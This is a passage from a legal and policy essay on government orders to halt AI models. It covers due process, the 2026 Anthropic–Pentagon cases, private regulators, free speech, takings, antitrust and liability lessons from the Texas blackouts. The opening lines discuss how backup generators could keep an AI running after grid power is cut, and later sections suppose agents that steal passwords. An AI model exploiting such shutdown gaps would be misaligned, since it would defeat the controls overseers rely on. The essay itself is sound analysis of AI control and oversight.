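The third step is the hardest. Anyone who can disable the generators can probably switch off the computers too, so cutting grid power adds little if the staff cooperate. If they don't, the generators start and the AI keeps running until the fuel runs out. With grid power cut, the authorities could limit how long the AI runs by stopping fuel deliveries.

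## Would a halt order stand up in court, and who would bear the losses?

A halt order would probably survive a court challenge if Congress had clearly authorized it, an official had evidence of a real emergency, and the company got a prompt hearing afterward. An order based on a law written for some other purpose would be much weaker. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, because Congress had not given the president that power. Even a lawful order would cause losses, and under current law many of them would fall on customers who had done nothing wrong.

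### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The Constitution's guarantee of due process usually entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes its property, but courts have long made an exception for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry had gone bad and demanded that the warehouse hand them over to be destroyed. The warehouse refused, so the city blocked deliveries to and from the building. The Supreme Court sided with the city, reasoning that rotten food is too dangerous to keep until a hearing and that the owner could sue afterward if the poultry had been sound.

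*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to an AI halt. A federal law let inspectors immediately stop a mining operation that endangered public health or safety. The Supreme Court upheld this power because the law set specific standards for using it and gave mine operators a quick way to respond. An operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar five-day deadline, but a request that isn't answered by then counts as denied.

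It is harder to say what counts as an emergency, and two courts reached different answers in cases involving Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon then excluded it under two laws. Both actions raised the question of when the government may act before hearing from a company, though neither was a halt order, since Claude stayed available to the public.

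In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting. To act without a hearing, the government needed more than a general appeal to national security. It needed a specific reason for urgency, such as a suspected terrorist group's ability to move its money before officials could freeze it. The court also thought a hearing would have prevented a mistake. In its four-page justification, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic could disable its models during a military operation, but the company showed that it could not access or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

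A month later, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the exclusion under the other law. That law lets an agency delay notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The majority found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then given it a fair chance to respond. Before the ruling, the government had argued that its loss in California did not decide the second case because the two designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

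The rulings suggest that an AI halt law should require the official to record, even if only in a few lines, why the order can't wait. The official could easily do so if an agent were breaking into computers, but not if the dispute were over how a model might behave next month.

The Pentagon's memo also conflicts with the proposed kill switch laws, which would require developers to be able to turn off their models. The Pentagon treated that ability as a danger to soldiers. Congress would have to decide whether military copies are exempt and who could stop one that malfunctioned.

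Courts may also be too slow to help a company while it is offline. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 to suspend the designation, and the court refused 28 days later. The final ruling came 200 days after the company filed its case. By comparison, the Commerce Department's June directive took Fable offline for 18 days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges who refused the suspension weighed military needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It would be harder to call the harm contained if a halt also took down hospitals and banks.

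### Can a private body give the order?

An industry body might know more about stopping AI safely than a government agency does, but the Constitution limits how much government power a private organization can exercise. The main recent warning is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA, the private regulator of securities brokers, tried to expel a firm through a fast-track procedure. The D.C. Circuit held that this was probably unlawful because the expulsion would take effect before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could review it.

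In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court was more accommodating. It upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company estimates how much money the program needs. The company only advised, and the Federal Communications Commission made the decisions.

A private control room that halted a model within minutes would look more like FINRA than like the adviser in the telephone case. Its defenders could reply that expulsion can destroy a firm, while a halt might last an hour. They could also cite MISO, a private nonprofit grid operator whose 2025 order cut off customers around New Orleans long before FERC could have reviewed it. But MISO was applying known limits on particular power lines under a standard FERC had approved, while someone halting an AI model would have to use much more judgment, which weakens the comparison.

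The safest arrangement legally is for the industry body to recommend a halt and a government duty officer to order it, but this puts the decision under political control. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board would be better protected from political pressure than any agency. However, the independence that would help a private board resist the White House may also prevent it from issuing binding orders by itself.

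Copying NERC exactly could also create legal problems, because FERC can reject NERC's standards but not rewrite them. Thomas reports that some courts have suggested a supervising agency must be able to edit a private body's rules. The SEC has that power over FINRA. Thomas would let the AI supervisor write its own rule if the industry body failed to produce an adequate one, but would limit the subjects it could cover.

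### Is stopping a model censorship?

The First Amendment protects most strongly against orders that stop speech before anyone hears it. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed publication would harm national security. A developer could argue that a model's answers are speech, or that its users have a right to receive them. The law on this is unsettled. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

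The best reply to a First Amendment objection is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York closed a bookstore because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court allowed the closure because the state was responding to illegal conduct and would have closed any other business for the same reason. By that logic, the government can stop an agent that is stealing passwords even if the same model also produces lawful writing.

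The reply is weaker when the danger is what a model tells people. If officials halt a model because it explains how to make a weapon or finds flaws in software, they are objecting to the content of its answers. They would need strong evidence and would have to show that a narrower step, such as blocking one kind of request, would not work. Officials might avoid much of this problem by ordering the narrower step first.

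### Could officials use the power to punish a company?

The right to free speech also protects a company that criticizes the government, and the Anthropic cases are a serious warning on this point. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took harmful action against it, and that the speech was the cause. The two courts in those cases disagreed about whether the speech was the cause.

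The appeals court relied on the order of events, as Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk only after it refused the Pentagon's contract terms. The majority concluded that this refusal, not the company's public criticism, was the reason for the designation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did not decide the speech question because she thought the law did not authorize the designation at all.

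The California court found unlawful retaliation because what officials had written and done did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Their justification complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its models, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security. After the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating for a contract.

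The appeals court's timeline is good evidence that the contract dispute caused the break, but it does less to explain why the government went beyond canceling the contract. Hegseth's February 27 announcement barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. The two courts may disagree partly because the California court was judging these broader measures, while the appeals court had only the narrower exclusion before it.

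Neither case is finished. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

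The government has more freedom when it chooses its suppliers than when it regulates a business, so the appeals ruling would not automatically protect a politically motivated halt. But the threat of a halt would be much stronger than the threat of losing military contracts. Anthropic estimated that the February and March measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A halt order could stop all its sales in an afternoon, and the company might give in to an unrelated demand before any judge had reviewed the order.

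A law can make such abuse harder without slowing the first response. It could separate the official who orders halts from the departments that buy AI, and forbid using an order to win contract terms. It could also let one officer halt a model for 72 hours but require a judge or an independent panel to approve anything longer. The panel would see the technical evidence, including any secret parts. A dishonest official could still do damage for three days, which is one reason to limit what a single officer can stop.

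### Must the government pay for what it stops?

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A developer could argue that even a temporary halt takes its model.

The closest precedent suggests that developers might not be compensated for a halt. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more important work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation because it had not taken possession of the mines or used them itself. A short AI halt is similar, since the developer keeps the model and can usually run it again.

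A developer would have a better case if the order lasted for years, or if officials took over its servers for their own purposes. When a restriction is not a seizure, courts usually weigh the financial harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. An AI company operating under a halt law would find it hard to argue that a halt was unexpected.

Customers would do even worse. In October 1917 the government requisitioned all the steel plate that one company would produce in 1918, which left a buyer named Omnia without the steel it had contracted to buy at a good price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that Omnia's loss was an indirect result of the order, so the government owed it nothing. A business that relied on a halted model would be in a similar position.

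Even moving customers from one company to another may not count as a taking. After the February 2021 storm, ERCOT transferred tens of thousands of customer contracts from a failed electricity retailer to other companies without paying for them. A bankruptcy judge rejected the retailer's takings claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Grid Didn’t Take Entrust’s Customer Contracts, Judge Rules* (2025), but a gross negligence claim against ERCOT survived.

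### When rivals stop together without an order

Suppose three developers discover that the same trick can make all their agents steal passwords. Their safety chiefs agree to take the agents offline until each company has a fix. An agreement among competitors to stop selling a product can violate antitrust law, even if it may be what the public would want, and anyone it harms can sue for three times their losses.

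Good intentions are not a complete defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

The developers' best reply is that their agreement is brief, concerns one flaw and leaves them free to compete on everything else. Courts often weigh the benefits of that kind of cooperation against its harm to competition. The developers would face less legal risk if they shared only the technical warning and each decided separately whether to stop. Separate decisions take longer, however, and one developer might stay online to win the others' customers.

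A binding order largely solves the antitrust problem, because the companies are then obeying the law instead of making a deal. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety work that companies do together without an order. Until then, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which offers some protection from antitrust claims. An exception should cover stopping a dangerous system but not agreeing on prices or keeping out new competitors.

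### Who paid for the Texas blackouts?

Power companies that shed load have strong legal protection, and the 2021 storm tested it. About 31,600 people sued, according to Curriden (2026), in *Texas Courts Cold as Ice to Winter Storm Uri Victims*. The first name on many of the court papers is that of Lauralene Butler Jackson, an 84-year-old who died alone in her home in Arlington after days without power. The courts have mostly ruled against the plaintiffs:

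| Who was sued | Role in the blackouts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Ordered the cuts | Immune from most lawsuits |
| Utilities that run the wires | Carried out the cuts | Ordinary negligence and nuisance claims failed; plaintiffs could rewrite their gross negligence claims |
| Power generators | Failed to produce enough electricity | All claims dismissed |

In *CPS Energy v. ERCOT* (2023), the Supreme Court of Texas held that ERCOT shares the state's immunity, even though it is a private nonprofit corporation. The majority reasoned that ERCOT performs an essential government service and answers to the state. It also noted that ERCOT would have to raise its fees to pay a judgment, so electricity customers would bear the cost, Courthouse News reports. Four of the nine justices disagreed, objecting that Texas had never before given immunity to a "purely private entity", according to JD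 Supra. The immunity would not block constitutional claims.

The utilities' protection comes partly from their tariffs, the state-approved terms on which they serve customers. The Texas Lawbook reports that a Texas appeals court dismissed the ordinary negligence claims because state law imposes no duty of ordinary care for emergency power cuts, but that it read the tariff as allowing claims for gross negligence. Gross negligence means knowing about an extreme risk and not caring.

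In 2025 the Texas Supreme Court narrowed those claims. Justice Lehrmann wrote in *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co. LLC* that the utilities had to follow ERCOT's orders "without delay". If a company does what binding rules plausibly require, courts presume that it was not indifferent to the harm. The plaintiffs therefore had to allege that the utilities could have reduced the deaths and injuries while still obeying the rules, but chose not to.

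Under the ruling, the utilities were well protected for what they did in the first rush to cut power. Their planning before the storm and their conduct in the following days could still support a claim if the plaintiffs had facts to back it. The court did not decide whether the utilities owed the plaintiffs any duty of care.

The generators won more completely. In March 2026 the Texas Supreme Court let their victory stand without giving reasons, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. The lower court had ruled that generators owed no duty to supply homes and businesses directly, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the law firm that represented them. A later suit by an investment firm formed to buy up storm claims also failed, according to *Court tosses investment firm’s Winter Storm Uri claims* (Davidson, 2026).

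People who must act in minutes have good reason to be given legal protection, and the 2003 blackout task force asked for it. But in Texas nearly every organization involved had a legal defense, so many families who lost someone got no compensation and no trial. The argument for limiting liability is also weaker for AI companies, because they can raise their prices to cover the risk of lawsuits. A wires utility can't simply do that, since regulators control what it can charge.

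### What an AI law would have to settle

Perez points out that US law does not assign responsibility when an AI stop fails, comes too late or turns out to be unjustified. The Texas cases suggest rules for companies that receive an order:

| What the company does | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|
| Obeys promptly | Customers can't sue it for the interruption |
| Stops more than the order requires because it can't separate users in time | The same protection, if it had no practical way to be more precise |
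| Can't carry out the order | No penalty if it says so at once and does what it can; a penalty if it neglected to build the required controls |
| Thinks the order is unlawful | It obeys first and challenges the order afterward |
| Delays or refuses | It pays a penalty, and people harmed during the delay can sue |
| Stops on its own before any order | Protection if it had credible evidence of danger |

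The second rule would have mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic cut off American customers whom the Commerce Department's directive did not cover. Without that rule, a company afraid of being sued might waste hours trying to sort its users. But the protection should shrink over time, because a company that still couldn't separate its users a year later would have chosen not to fix the problem.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets penalties by the day, but an agent can do most of its damage in an hour. The law could set separate deadlines for complying with a halt order, such as ten minutes to close an account and an hour to stop a model everywhere, and require companies to show in drills that they can meet them. Legal protection for obeying an order should not cover the flaw that made the order necessary. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to welcome a halt as a way to avoid lawsuits.

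Customers harmed by a mistaken halt are the hardest group to protect. The warehouse in the 1908 case could at least sue later if the inspectors were wrong. Today, federal law bars most damage claims over officials' policy judgments, and a decision to halt a model would probably count as one. A court could cancel the order, but that would not compensate a business for the days it lost. The business probably couldn't recover from the developer either, since contracts often excuse a company from performing when a government order prevents it.

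Congress could pay for these losses instead. It has already done something similar for the grid. If a power company incurs substantial costs in obeying a grid security emergency order and can't otherwise recover them, FERC must set up a way for it to recover them. For AI, a small charge on developers could support a compensation fund. If one mistaken halt a year caused $100 million in losses and developers had a combined annual revenue of $200 billion, the charge would be 0.05% of their revenue.

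The law would also have to define "mistaken". In the earlier alarm example, only 9% of alarms were real, yet stopping the model was still better than doing nothing. An official who acts on such an alarm will usually turn out to be wrong, despite having acted reasonably. The fund should therefore pay whenever the danger turns out not to have been real, without requiring proof that the official was at fault. Penalties for the official should depend on what they knew at the time.

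Customers such as hospitals would have less reason to keep backup systems if they expected full compensation for their losses. The fund could pay essential services first, cover only part of other businesses' losses, and require both to show that they had tried to keep operating. Injuries and deaths would need separate treatment, because a family harmed when a hospital's software stopped working had no chance to arrange a backup.
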